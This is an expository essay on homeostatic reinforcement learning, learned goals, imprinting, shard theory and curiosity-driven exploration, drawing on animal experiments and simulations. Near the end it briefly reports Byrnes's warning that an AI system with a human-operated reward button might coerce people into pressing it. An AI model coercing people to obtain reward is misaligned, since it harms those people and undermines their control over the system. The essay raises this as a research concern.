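If an animal minimises drive over time, it should eat before a deficit appears, a behaviour that puzzled Hull. In a 1980 experiment that Keramati and Gutkin use as a test case, rats received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. The temperature drop was clear on the first day and had disappeared by the eighth. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance.

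Suppose a cue comes one step before body temperature drops by 2 degrees, drive is the square of the deviation from the setpoint, and the discount factor is 0.9. An animal that does nothing has a drive of 0 and then 4, for a discounted total of 3.6. An animal that warms itself by 1 degree at the cue has a drive of 1 and then 1, for a total of 1.9. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned to warm up at the cue for this reason. The review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) extends the argument to fever. A fever moves body temperature away from its setpoint for a while, but it helps to clear the infection and so reduces the total deviation.

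A rival theory, allostasis, holds that the body anticipates a demand by shifting its setpoint. In the version Keramati and Gutkin discuss, the responses to this shift are reflexes like shivering. Their own theory predicts that an animal could also learn an arbitrary action, such as pressing a lever for warmth when it hears a sound that signals cold.

The theory can also deal with Hull's other problems. Money becomes valuable in the same way as the lit bakery window, by predicting reward. Food delivered into a vein isn't rewarding, because the brain estimates from taste and smell how much a mouthful will reduce the drive, without waiting for digestion, and food in a vein has no taste. An experiment on thirsty animals supports this. The animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenter then switched off the green key and made a yellow key deliver water, into the mouth for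 one group and directly into the stomach for the other. Only the first group started pecking the yellow key. But water satisfied thirst equally well by either route, and animals that received it by both routes stopped once the total was enough. Saccharin makes the brain's estimate too high, because it tastes of calories it doesn't contain.

### The salt experiment

In all these cases, the animal could have learned the value of each cue from experience. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) designed an experiment in which the animal's experience would mislead it about the cue's current value.

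In one experiment, researchers put twelve rats in a chamber where a metal lever sometimes slid out of the wall with a sound. Each time, a tube then squirted 9% salt water into the rat's mouth. This is about three times as salty as the sea, and rats find it disgusting. A different lever, with its own sound, came before a squirt of sugar water, and a third came before nothing. The liquid arrived whether or not the rats pressed a lever. After at least fifty pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

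One night the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that imitate a severe lack of sodium, a condition the animals had never been in. The next day the salt lever appeared without any liquid. The rats approached it the first time they saw it, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pushed it down over 1,000% more than on any previous day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change, so the drugs had not just made them more excitable. The rats didn't taste the salt water again until later that day, and they now reacted to it mostly with the tongue movements that rats make to pleasant tastes. A few days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the lever had lost most of its appeal.

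These results are hard to explain if the rats relied only on cached values. Cached values are stored estimates, like those in Q-learning, that change only with new experience. Suppose the salt lever had a cached value of −1, a pleasant taste counts as +1, and the learner moves a tenth of the way towards each new result. One pleasant taste would raise the estimate only to −0.8, and the rats approached the lever before they had experienced one. Separate estimates for each bodily state wouldn't help much either, because the estimate for "salt lever while short of sodium" would have been blank, which might explain indifference but not eagerness.

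The rats must have remembered that the lever predicted a salty taste, and evaluated that taste when they saw the lever again. The homeostatic theory can explain this if the learner remembers outcomes as well as values. For a rat at its sodium setpoint, one unit of salt raises the drive from 0 to 1, a reward of −1. But for a rat with a deficit of 2, the same unit lowers the drive from 2 to 1, a reward of +1. Keramati and Gutkin describe a version of their learner that predicts the outcome and then calculates the reward from the current state of the body. A simpler version that stores only the value of each action would have avoided the lever.

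Part of this ability must be innate. Laboratory animals almost never run short of sodium, as Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) note in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, so these rats had no chance to learn that salt relieves the deficit. The link between the deficit and the taste of salt was a value prior, but the rats had to learn which lever went with the taste. Rats could hardly have evolved to value a metal lever, but the learned association gave it the innate value of the taste.

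Despite this result, animals may still use cached values in some situations. In earlier studies, rats that had learned an action that produced salt didn't perform it more when salt-deprived until they had tasted salt in that state. Robinson and Berridge think the results differ because a lever that signals salt can become attractive in itself, whereas a rat deciding whether to act relies on its memory of how the action turned out. If they are right, a new need can redirect an animal immediately when a suitable cue is present, but more slowly when the animal has to think of the goal without one.

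The brain mechanism is less clear. Robinson and Berridge found a large increase in activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward circuitry, when salt-deprived rats encountered the cue. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the same region had no effect on salt appetite.

### A hungry and thirsty mouse

The drive formula seems to imply that an animal with several needs should take whatever reduces drive most. An animal that was more thirsty than hungry would drink until the two deficits were equal, then alternate between eating and drinking. Philosophers have worried about the point of equality since Aristotle, who asked whether someone equally hungry and thirsty would be stuck between food and drink. Later writers replaced the person with a donkey and called the problem Buridan's ass.

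Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, gave mice a choice between food and water. They kept fifteen mice short of both and held each one's head in place in front of two spouts, one for water and one for salted liquid food. A "go" odour meant that either was available, and the mouse's first lick decided which it got. Another odour meant that neither was available. The mice made hundreds of choices in each of 22 sessions, until they were full.

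They neither got stuck nor alternated. A mouse would choose water many times in a row, switch suddenly to food, stay with food for a while and then switch back. When the two needs were roughly balanced, it repeated its previous choice more than 90% of the time. If only the current needs had mattered, that figure would have been close to 50%. The statistical curve that Richman and colleagues fitted to these runs implies an average length of about sixteen choices. Needs still had an influence, since thirstier mice chose water more often, but the previous choice was a better guide to the next one. (The researchers measured each need by how much more the mouse went on to consume before it stopped, so the measure isn't independent of the mouse's later choices.)

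To test whether a sudden increase in thirst would force a switch from eating to drinking, researchers used light to activate thirst neurons for ten seconds at a time in mice that were hungry but not thirsty. Sometimes the mouse switched to water and sometimes it kept eating, even though the stimulation was the same. When it did switch, it often kept drinking for at least ten seconds after the light went off.

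Richman and colleagues explain this with a model borrowed from physics, in which a ball moves through a landscape with two valleys, one for food and one for water. Hunger deepens the food valley and thirst deepens the water valley. Random jolts keep the ball moving, usually within one valley but occasionally over the ridge into the other. The model correctly predicted that a mouse would be more likely to switch after a longer wait between choices, even though its needs had not changed. The researchers also recorded from many brain regions at once and found that about 20% of neurons carried information about the next choice in the second before the odour arrived. In the same way, the donkey already has a goal when the food and water appear, so it doesn't starve.

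The choice between needs therefore depends on what the animal was already doing. Persisting with one need may be sensible in the wild, where water and food can be far apart and an animal that switched often would spend much of its time walking between them. The spouts in this experiment were equally easy to reach, so persisting didn't save the mice any travel. They may have a built-in tendency to persist that suits other environments better, though Richman and colleagues did not test this.

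### One learner or one per need

The homeostatic theory combines all needs into a single drive before any learning. An alternative is to give each need its own learner and resolve any conflict between them when the agent has to act. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared the two designs in a simulation.

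The agent lives on a grid with four resources, each concentrated around a different spot. Its four internal variables start at 0.5, have a setpoint of 5 and fall by 0.004 per step. Staying near one resource restores one variable while the other three run down. The agent sees only the squares around it and learns over a single life of 30,000 steps. One design uses a single neural network, trained on the fall in overall drive. The other uses four smaller networks with the same total number of adjustable weights, each trained on one need alone. Each network rates every possible move, and the agent takes the move with the highest total. For example, if the water network rates left at 5 and right at 1, and the food network rates them at 0 and 3, the totals are 5 and 4, so the agent goes left.

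The single learner needed a long period of random moves at the start, and improved as the researchers extended this period towards 10,000 steps. The four-part agent matched or beat the best single learners with almost no random moves. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that this is because each network leads the agent to places where the others can learn. When the agent goes left for water, for example, the food network learns from places it would never have led the agent to.

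Halfway through the agents' lives, the researchers fixed one internal variable at 20, which was 15 units above its setpoint. The four-part agent kept the other three variables steady, but the single learner's control of them broke down and did not clearly recover. Dulberg and colleagues attribute the general robustness of separate learners to their being less sensitive to changes that don't concern them. The reward formula probably contributed too. It used exponents of 4 and 2, so the fixed variable alone produced a drive of $\sqrt{15^4} = 225$. Correcting another deficit from 1 to 0 then reduced the drive only from 225.002 to 225, a reward of about 0.002 instead of the 1 it would earn if all the other variables were at their setpoints. Each network in the four-part agent was rewarded only for its own need, so the fixed variable didn't shrink the other networks' rewards.

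*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), a later study by the same group, covered a wider range of environments. The agents with separate learners again explored without being made to, coped better with changing environments, and still did well as the number of needs increased.

Using separate learners leaves open how much each should count. Adding up the ratings works if all the networks use the same scale, as they did here, because every variable had the same setpoint and formula. Doubling the rewards for water would have doubled the water network's influence. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that another learner could adjust each network's weight as circumstances change, but that learner would need its own reward.

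### Play, risk and reproduction

An agent that cares only about its setpoints has no reason to act when all its needs are met and it expects them to stay met. But well-fed young animals chase each other and wrestle. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory covers only rewards with a corresponding regulatory system in the body, and they list novelty and social rewards among those it can't yet explain. As far as anyone knows, play is another such reward.

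Anticipation of future needs partly explains exploration, since a mouse that explores today may know where to find water tomorrow. But young animals explore before they have had much chance to learn that exploring is useful. The four-part agent's wandering doesn't explain this either, because it is a by-product of pursuing unmet needs. Yoshida and colleagues accept that homeostatic agents may need separate rewards for novelty and surprise, which they describe as complementary to homeostatic rewards.

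Risk poses a different difficulty, because the theory makes a definite prediction that behaviour doesn't always match. If drive is the square of the deficit, an animal that lacks two units of food gets a reward of 3 from one certain unit. An even chance of two units or none is worth only 2 on average, so the animal should take the certain unit. This fits a good deal of cautious behaviour, but animals and people sometimes gamble. A bird that needs two seeds to survive a cold night should prefer an even chance of two to the certainty of one, because with one seed it will certainly die. A smooth drive function doesn't include this survival threshold. People also tend to take risks to avoid losses but play safe with gains. Keramati and Gutkin say that their form of drive doesn't capture this difference, though a different function might.

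Reproduction is the most serious omission, because natural selection favours survival only as a means to reproduction. A parent that goes hungry to feed its young moves away from its own setpoints. Keramati and Gutkin fairly reply that stability still explains a large share of motivated behaviour, but in doing so they concede the omission.

Supporters of the theory have responded by adding new setpoints. Yoshida and colleagues cite a 2025 study of a circuit that appears to keep an animal's social contact in balance. The circuit is in the hypothalamus, a brain region that also regulates hunger and thirst. They also point to recent evidence that hunger changes how animals care for their young and help each other, and hope that a model with several interacting drives will account for it. Gutkin helped create the theory, so their review is probably not the most critical assessment of it. Adding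 setpoints risks explaining any behaviour by inventing one after the fact. Sodium is a convincing case because researchers can measure it in the blood, change it with an injection and see what the animal does. The evidence for a social setpoint is beginning to look similar, but there is no comparable evidence for play.

Engineers have applied the theory well beyond small grids. Yoshida and colleagues describe homeostatic agents that learn from camera images and control simulated bodies with many joints, and one system that runs on a real robot. Some of the simulated agents learned to move their whole bodies with no reward for moving, because they had to reach food. Their designers still had to decide which variables the agents would regulate and at what levels. Keramati and Gutkin attribute those decisions in animals to evolution, along with the exponents that determine how steeply each need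 grows.

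## How a few drives give rise to many learned goals

Setpoints for food, water and temperature can explain why a hungry person eats, but they don't obviously explain why the same person would spend ten years training to be a doctor, often tired and short of money. Medical schools are too recent for humans to have evolved a drive to attend them, so anyone who wants a medical degree has learned to want it. That goal must get its value from somewhere, and it may or may not still depend on the drives it grew out of.

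### From a bun to a coin

A secondary reward is something that becomes rewarding because it has repeatedly come before primary rewards such as food. Money is the usual example. Suppose a hungry girl helps at a market stall, receives a coin and spends it on a bun worth 10 units of reward. She has one estimate for the value of holding a coin and another for the value of helping at the stall, both starting at zero. At each step, she moves the relevant estimate halfway towards the value of what has just followed, with a discount factor of 0.9.

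| After round | Value of holding a coin | Value of helping at the stall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 4.5 |

Helping is still worth nothing after the first round, because the coin had no value to her when she received it. If she keeps repeating this, the coin's value approaches 10 and the value of helping approaches 9. She then has two goals that she wasn't born with, both of which get all their value from hunger.

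The coin can stay attractive when she is full, because it buys more than food. Juechems and Summerfield mention early conditioning experiments in which animals valued a cue more if it had come before both food and water than if it had come before only one of them. Money comes before so many different things that some unmet need nearly always keeps it attractive.

This kind of learning alone can't lead anyone to study medicine, because value moves back only one step per round. If each day of a ten-year training counts as a step, the girl would have to complete the training 3,650 times before any value reached the first day, yet people decide to study medicine without ever having done it.

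### Planned goals and borrowed ones

An agent that can plan can learn a goal without repetition. The girl knows that the town's doctor lives comfortably, that doctors need degrees and that degrees require exams. By combining these facts, she can make the exam a subgoal before she has sat one. Molinaro and Collins similarly describe the goal of becoming a doctor as resting partly on an expected salary and the comforts it would buy, which ties the goal to innate setpoints through a model of the world.

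A planner that compared whole futures would soon run out of time, because three options a month for ten years give $3^{120}$ possible paths, or about $10^{57}$. Juechems and Summerfield think that people instead settle on a goal first, then judge each choice by whether it brings them closer to it. In their example, a high school student decides to become a lawyer. She then works out that she needs law school, that law school needs good exam results, and that she should perhaps not see her friends tonight. Having the goal makes these later decisions much easier, but it doesn't explain why she chose law.

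People often adopt their goals from others. Molinaro and Collins treat other people's behaviour as an easier guide than working out a goal's value oneself, since a goal that others pursue is probably attainable and worth pursuing. In the studies they review, children who watch an adult often take up the adult's aim without copying every movement, particularly when the aim is easy to infer. Children are also selective about whom they copy. Belonging to the same group can be enough for a child to copy someone, even if the group shares only a T-shirt colour. Familiarity, cultural similarity and power also affect whose goals people adopt, and people favour goals that fit their existing preferences.

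An agent that copies another's goal can infer the wrong one. A doctor's son might conclude that his mother works for the salary when she works to help her patients, and would then acquire a goal she never had. The motive behind goal contagion could be learned or innate. The child may have learned that copying his parents usually turns out well, in which case the copied goal depends on secondary reward, or he may have an innate wish for their approval.

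### Setpoints for status and savings

A borrowed or planned goal can start to produce rewards of its own. Juechems and Summerfield call the target states that people learn "cognitive setpoints", and count moral worth and professional status among them. As with the body's setpoints, the reward comes from reducing the distance between the current state and the target. If a medical student has passed four of twelve exams, passing a fifth reduces her distance from eight exams to seven, which is rewarding even though it neither feeds nor warms her. The distance can also grow while a person does nothing. Unpaid credit card debt, for example, grows much as thirst does.

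The proposal fits some familiar behaviour. People work hard to finish puzzles and climb mountains when finishing is the only apparent reward. Molinaro and Collins note that runners' satisfaction after a marathon depends on the time they had aimed for, so one runner can be pleased with a four-hour finish and another disappointed.

Direct evidence for a setpoint is harder to find. Juechems and Summerfield cite a 1997 study of New York taxi drivers, who tended to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even on days when customers were plentiful. A driver who wanted to earn as much as possible for his hours would stay out longer on those days. But Henry Farber later analysed much larger records of taxi trips and found that drivers generally work more when earnings are higher, so income targets may be weaker or less common than they appeared in the 1997 study.

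In a study by Juechems and colleagues, participants stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. Their pay depended on whichever animal they had fewer of, so two lions and six elephants earned two units. On each turn they chose between offers of different numbers of each animal. The imbalance in the zoo influenced their choices about as much as the size of the offers did. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in valuation, tracked how far a choice corrected the imbalance, regardless of the total number of animals. People can evidently respond to a shortage of something arbitrary much as they respond to a shortage of water. However, the payment rule made balance profitable, so anyone who only wanted the money would also have corrected the imbalance.

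Juechems and Summerfield say they don't know how people set these setpoints. They suspect a mixture of means-end reasoning, social influence and a sense of identity, with some arbitrariness.

### The circle between goals and rewards

Molinaro and Collins make a more definite proposal, that people choose goals by their value. They add that people sometimes try a less familiar goal instead of the most valuable one. They accept that their account is circular, since goals determine what counts as a reward and rewards determine the value of goals.

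There is evidence that goals and rewards influence each other. People can value a neutral outcome they have never encountered before, and learn from it immediately, as long as it fits their current goal. They also tend to return to goals that have previously rewarded them.

The circle is less of a problem when it is spread over time, because today's goal determines today's reward, which changes the value of tomorrow's goals. Suppose a boy values chess and the violin at 1 each and picks chess by tossing a coin. Winning a game gives him a reward of 2, because winning is now what he wants. If he moves his estimate of chess halfway toward that reward, chess is worth 1.5 and the violin is still worth 1, so he will probably choose chess again tomorrow. Two children with identical drives could end up in different professions this way. Molinaro and Collins suggest that the circle may explain how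 specific interests develop, and that drug-seeking is an extreme case, in which the drug boosts reward so much that the person keeps choosing drug-related goals.

But the circle can only amplify existing differences in value. If every goal were worth zero and reaching a goal brought no reward, every value would stay at zero. Something outside the circle has to supply the first reward or make success rewarding.

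### A large learner and a small steering system

*Two subsystems* (2026), an essay by Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, proposes where in the brain that outside contribution comes from. The essay, part of a series on brain-like AI, divides the brain into two parts. The "Learning Subsystem" makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and amygdala. Its learning rules are innate, but its connections start out random, so its early outputs are useless to the animal. The "Steering Subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits that the genome specifies.

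One group of neurons in the hypothalamus responds to undernourishment by producing hunger, making food rewarding, reducing fertility and dulling pain. According to Byrnes, the cortex learns in broadly similar ways in squirrels and humans. They learn different things largely because a squirrel's steering circuits reward it for burying nuts, while a human's circuits reward something like social status.

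Some steering circuits act without learning. Mice have one that makes them run when it detects an expanding dark blob overhead, which is often a diving bird. A mouse that had to learn this by experience might be killed in the first attack.

The model's main difficulty is that the genome can't attach a reward to a concept the brain hasn't learned yet. Experience determines which neurons come to represent birds, debts or medical degrees, so no gene can specify a connection to them. Byrnes thinks this is why mammals have two visual systems. The visual cortex learns whatever patterns turn up in the animal's life, while the superior colliculus, in the brainstem, detects a few patterns that were useful for the animal's ancestors to detect.

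In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2025), Byrnes imagines that an acquaintance called Rita makes a political remark implying that he is stupid. The remark hurts, but recognising it as an insult takes learned knowledge of grammar, politics and Rita. Learning to connect insults with hurt would itself require a signal that marks some remarks as hurtful, and some circuit would have to produce that signal without understanding the remarks.

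Byrnes's proposed solution relies on predictors that each learn to forecast one innate reaction and have a fixed connection to the steering subsystem. After a few painful experiences, the predictor for cringing responds to the thought "I am about to be punched in the stomach". The thought of somebody else being punched activates some of the same neurons, so the predictor responds weakly to that too. This gives the steering subsystem a crude sign of what another person feels, and an innate circuit can react to it with a reward, a penalty or a further feeling. A girl who imagines her grandmother's pride at her future graduation could feel a small reward now, even though her genes encode nothing specific to graduations.

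This would also give her a motive to adopt the goals of people she admires if, as Byrnes believes, humans have an innate drive to be liked and admired. His evidence is that children want admiration from a very young age, and that he would be more pleased to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thought well of him than that an obscure official did, even one who could help him more. This evidence is weaker than the salt experiment because even a small child has had thousands of chances to learn that approval comes with food and comfort, while a laboratory rat has had no chance to learn that salt relieves a sodium deficit.

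Another objection is that people copy much of this from others instead of working it out themselves. Byrnes illustrates planning with someone who thinks of ordering a princess cake and finds the idea appealing. *Social agency* (2026) argues that Byrnes has merely picked up from other people an association between thinking about food and ordering some, and isn't planning from a model of the world at all. A closed café would help distinguish the two explanations, since a planner should quickly find another way to get cake. If the objection is right about most human goals, copying explains much of what Molinaro and Collins attribute to planning.

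### What chicks prefer before they have seen anything

The model requires that a crude innate detector can train a much more precise learned one. Filial imprinting, which researchers have studied for decades, is a good test case. Soon after hatching, a young bird learns to recognise and follow a particular object. In nature this is almost always its mother, but goslings have also imprinted on boots and boxes.

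Byrnes sketches how this could work in a gosling. A simple visual circuit responds to anything roughly mother-like. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, each response trains a learned predictor to give a high score to whatever the gosling is seeing. The predictor then stops learning permanently, and the steering subsystem rewards the gosling for being near anything that scores highly. The gosling thus learns to stay near one particular goose, even though its genome specified only roughly what a mother looks like.

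Rosa-Salva, Mayer and Vallortigara (2019), in *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks*, tested the innate part. They hatched chicks in complete darkness and played them music about a day later, because the preference appears only after some general stimulation. The next day they put each chick in a running wheel between a stuffed hen and a box covered with small pieces of another stuffed hen. The box had the same colours and texture as the hen but no recognisable body. Ten of the twelve chicks ran further towards the intact hen, one ran further towards the box, and one ran equally far towards both. On average, the chicks did 63% of their running towards the hen. This is a modest preference in a small sample, but the chicks had never seen anything before the test, so they can't have learned it by sight.

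The preference is not very precise. Chicks in the same study favoured a stuffed duck with a visible head over one with a covered head, but showed no such preference between two polecats. *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* (2005) found that newly hatched chicks approach moving dots that follow an animal's gait, even a cat's. According to *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* (2024), they also favour red, which is prominent on a hen's head, and objects that move by themselves. Few things near a nest other than a hen have all these features.

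The chicks then learn something far more detailed. McCabe (2026), in *Filial Imprinting*, reviews experiments in which fifteen minutes with a rotating red box gave chicks a preference for it that lasted at least two days. After four fifty-minute sessions with a stuffed jungle fowl, chicks could tell that bird from another with similar plumage. This learning depends on a small region of the forebrain, and chicks don't imprint if researchers remove it beforehand. A toxin that impairs imprinting leaves the innate preference intact, which suggests that the two have separate mechanisms.

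The innate preference also affects what chicks learn. *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* (2021) reports that chicks form stronger attachments to the kinds of objects they approach spontaneously. Byrnes's model requires this link between innate preference and learning. McCabe describes a similar theory of human face recognition, in which newborns' attention to face-like patterns gives them the chance to learn particular faces.

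Some details don't fit Byrnes's sketch. In one experiment that McCabe reviews, chicks trained on one object preferred it less after researchers showed them a different one the next day. The preference weakened less in chicks trained for an hour than in those trained for fifteen minutes. A predictor that had stopped learning wouldn't change like this, but chicks stay sensitive for days, so their predictor may still have been learning. For a while, chicks also prefer a slightly unfamiliar version of the object they are learning about. A circuit that rewarded only the closest match would not produce this preference, which McCabe thinks helps chicks get to know their mother from different angles.

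Imprinting is an easy case because simple features are enough to pick out a hen. No simple visual feature distinguishes a medical degree from a parking permit, so the degree would have to get its value through things that steering circuits can detect, such as food, warmth or signs of another person's approval.

### Reward without wanting reward

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, two AI alignment researchers, argue in their "shard theory" of human values that reward shapes people's learned goals but is not itself what people are really after. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, illustrates the theory with a friend's smile. The smile activates a person's reward circuitry, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or telling a joke. After enough such events, the person has a "shard",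 a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. A friendship shard might favour going out on Saturday night, while another shard, formed by success at school, favours staying in to study. On this theory, a medical student's ambition is probably the combined effect of several shards with different histories.

Turner argues in a separate essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, that rewarding an agent can give it goals other than getting reward. Suppose an engineer rewards a robot whenever it picks up litter. Each reward strengthens whatever the robot was computing just before, which might include noticing litter, heading towards it and putting it in a bin. This process doesn't require the robot to represent its reward signal or to want it. Turner concludes that the robot might come to value clean streets, or something close to them, but probably would not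 primarily value the number in its reward register.

The salt experiment partly supports this view, since nothing suggests that the rats represented a reward signal in addition to the salt. But it fits poorly with the idea that a goal has to develop from rewarded thoughts, because the rats approached the lever before any reward had reinforced that behavior.

ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, makes a related criticism after comparing the theory with research on human learning. Shards resemble the results of conditioning, which attaches a response to a situation, but people also have "top-down" influences that can make their values less dependent on the situation. In a set of lecture slides, De Font Reaulx (2026) gives the example of someone who wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories and then wants it less, without any new reward or punishment. De Font Reaulx proposes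 that the brain treats a reward as evidence about how valuable something is, so other evidence can also change the value the brain assigns to it.

Turner's claim also depends on how an agent learns and chooses. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an internet forum, reports an objection from the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A program that simulates many possible futures and picks the one with the highest predicted reward is aiming at reward fairly literally, unlike one that only repeats habits that reward has strengthened. People probably do some of both, but when they imagine the future, they usually predict concrete outcomes, such as eating a meal or making a grandmother proud, rather than reward itself.

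Byrnes, Pope and Turner agree that the brain learns its concepts during life, that innate circuits supply the rewards, and that explicit goals such as getting out of debt are not innate drives. They disagree about how much the innate circuits contain. Pope and Turner describe the reward circuitry as crude and attribute most of the complexity of human values to learning. Byrnes expects a long list of specific drives, including ones behind guilt, loyalty, a sense of fairness and the fear of spiders. The chick experiments don't settle the disagreement, because the innate preference for heads is crude, as Pope and Turner would expect, but chicks also have separate preferences for colour and for several kinds of motion.

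Byrnes is also less confident that a learner won't pursue its reward signal. In *The technical alignment problem* (2026), he warns that an AI system with a human-operated reward button might coerce people into pressing it. Since pressing the button reliably comes before reward, it could acquire value just as the girl's coin did.

### Goals that outlive the drive behind them

In 1937 the American psychologist Gordon Allport argued that a learned goal can become independent of the drive that produced it. He called this "functional autonomy". One of his examples is a man who first went to sea to earn a living. He later became a wealthy banker but still longed for the sea.

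The banker clearly no longer needs the wages, but another drive may have taken over. The sea may offer him excitement, the company of people he likes or a reminder of being young. If so, the goal still depends on a drive, just a different one, as with the coin that stays attractive when the girl isn't hungry. Byrnes is similarly unsure whether the desire for power and influence is an innate drive or something people learn to want because it gets them other things.

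Allport also cited an experiment in which rats whose ears had been irritated with collodion, a sticky solution, kept scratching after their ears had healed. This looks more like a habit than a goal. To show that the rats still had a goal, an experimenter would have to prevent scratching from producing its old result and see whether the rats found another way to produce it. The banker passes this test if he buys a boat when he can't get a place on a ship.

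People sometimes keep pursuing a goal after it stops being the best choice. Molinaro and Collins describe a study in which participants had to reach either of two equally distant targets as fast as possible. Partway there, a disruption moved them closer to the target they had not chosen. They typically kept heading for the original target, although switching would have been faster. But this persistence may just reflect the mental effort of changing plans, and it lasted for moments rather than decades.

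A learned goal might also survive because the person hasn't found out that reaching it is no longer rewarding. Suppose a person values a goal at 10, reaching it stops bringing any reward, and each new result moves their estimate a tenth of the way towards that result. The estimate falls to 9 after one disappointment and to about 1.2 after twenty. Someone who goes sailing every weekend would soon correct the estimate, while someone who only daydreams about sailing could keep an outdated one for life. Apparent autonomy is therefore least informative for goals that people rarely reach, such as earning a medical degree, which they usually do only once.

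The best evidence for functional autonomy would be a goal that a person reaches often, pursues flexibly and still values after researchers have removed or separately satisfied every other need it might serve. If the banker could get excitement, company and memories on land and still wanted to sail every weekend, Allport's explanation would be more plausible. Nobody could run this test completely, because a critic can always propose another hidden drive. But the test could rule out specific explanations, as the salt experiment ruled out the rats' previous experience of the lever.

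Cognitive setpoints would explain how a goal could become truly autonomous. If getting closer to a goal is rewarding in itself, each success restores the goal's value, and the goal can keep its appeal after the original drive disappears. However, the brain would then need some way to turn success at an arbitrary goal into reward, and Molinaro and Collins list this mechanism as an open question. If that ability is innate, the banker's love of sailing no longer depends on hunger but still depends on an innate satisfaction in achieving things.

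## Choosing goals by curiosity and learning progress

In 1950, the psychologist Harry Harlow and his colleagues reported that rhesus monkeys repeatedly solved mechanical puzzles for no reward and got better with practice. A pin, a hook and a hasp held each puzzle shut. When the researchers later added food as a reward, the monkeys did worse. Harlow proposed that monkeys have a drive to manipulate objects, separate from hunger and thirst.

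This is an example of intrinsic motivation, which means reward for exploring, learning or mastering something with no outside payoff. The simulations with empty boxes showed how evolution could produce such a reward, but a general liking for manipulation does little to help an agent choose what to manipulate. A monkey in a toolshed could satisfy it with any object there. Engineers who want curious machines have had to choose a more specific signal, one that assigns a number to each thing the agent could do next.

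Colas and colleagues divide these signals into knowledge-based ones, which depend on how well the agent predicts what will happen, and competence-based ones, which depend on how well it achieves goals it has set itself. A child who drops a spoon to see how it bounces is seeking knowledge, while one who tries to make it land in a cup is seeking competence.

### Novelty and surprise

An agent that seeks novelty can count how often it has reached each situation and reward itself with $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the count. The first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. This reward leads the agent to explore all of a small world, but a large world always contains something new, and *Scaling Goal-based Exploration via Pruning Proto-goals* points out that an agent's lifetime is far too short to cover it all. An agent that seeks only novelty could spend its whole lifetime on trivial differences,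 such as those between one pebble and another.

A signal based on surprise rewards the agent for its prediction errors. These can occur even with familiar objects, such as a kettle that suddenly plays music. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) explains that measuring novelty requires a model of which situations are common, while measuring prediction error requires a model of how the agent's actions lead from one situation to the next.

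Surprise fails as a reward when something stays unpredictable. The standard example is a television that shows random static. The agent never learns to predict the next picture, so its prediction error and its reward for watching both stay high. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this by adding a randomly changing TV to a simulated maze. The TV drastically slowed the agents' learning, though in long runs some of them learned to reach the maze's reward consistently. An agent can also get stuck on something that isn't random if its learning algorithm is weak or it sees too little of its surroundings.

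One remedy is to have the agent predict only what it can affect, so that it gets no reward for watching static on a screen it can't control. But researchers defeated this remedy by giving the agent a remote control, as described in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). The agent could then affect the TV but still couldn't predict what would appear on it.

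An older remedy, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, is to reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. Static never becomes more predictable, so it should produce no reward. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compared this signal with several others in a purpose-built 30×30 grid, where each square has a screen of 200 on-off pixels. A square in the left half keeps the same pattern on every visit, while a square in the right half shows a new random one each time. An agent's best prediction for a random screen is 0.5 for every pixel, which gives an error of $\sqrt{200 \times 0.5^2} = 7.07$.

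Bhaskara and Wang also proposed a signal of their own:

$$r = e_{\text{now}} - e_{\text{final}}$$

Here $e_{\text{now}}$ is the agent's current error for a square, and $e_{\text{final}}$ is the error that would remain after training. The formula comes from adding up every improvement the agent will make. If its error for a square falls from 5 to 3 and then to 1, the improvements are 2 and 2, and their sum, 4, is the first error minus the last. For a square with a fixed pattern and a current error of 5, the reward is about 5, because the final error is near zero. For static, both errors are about 7, so the reward is close to zero.

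The agent can't know the final error in advance, so a second network, the "critic", learns to estimate it from the error that remains after each update. This is easier than predicting the screen, because the critic only has to learn how hard each square is to predict, not what it shows. After 400 of the 35,000 steps, its estimate for the random squares was within 5% of the true value.

The table shows each agent's final error on the learnable half of the grid, averaged over five runs. In the "Random network" method, the agent learns to imitate a fixed network with random weights. It imitates the network poorly on inputs it has rarely seen, so the imitation error is a rough measure of novelty.

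| What guided the agent | Final error |
|---|---|
| Current error minus estimated final error | 1.86 |
| Random network that receives the agent's location | 2.22 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Fall in error after one update | 2.94 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Random network that receives the screen | 6.84 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |

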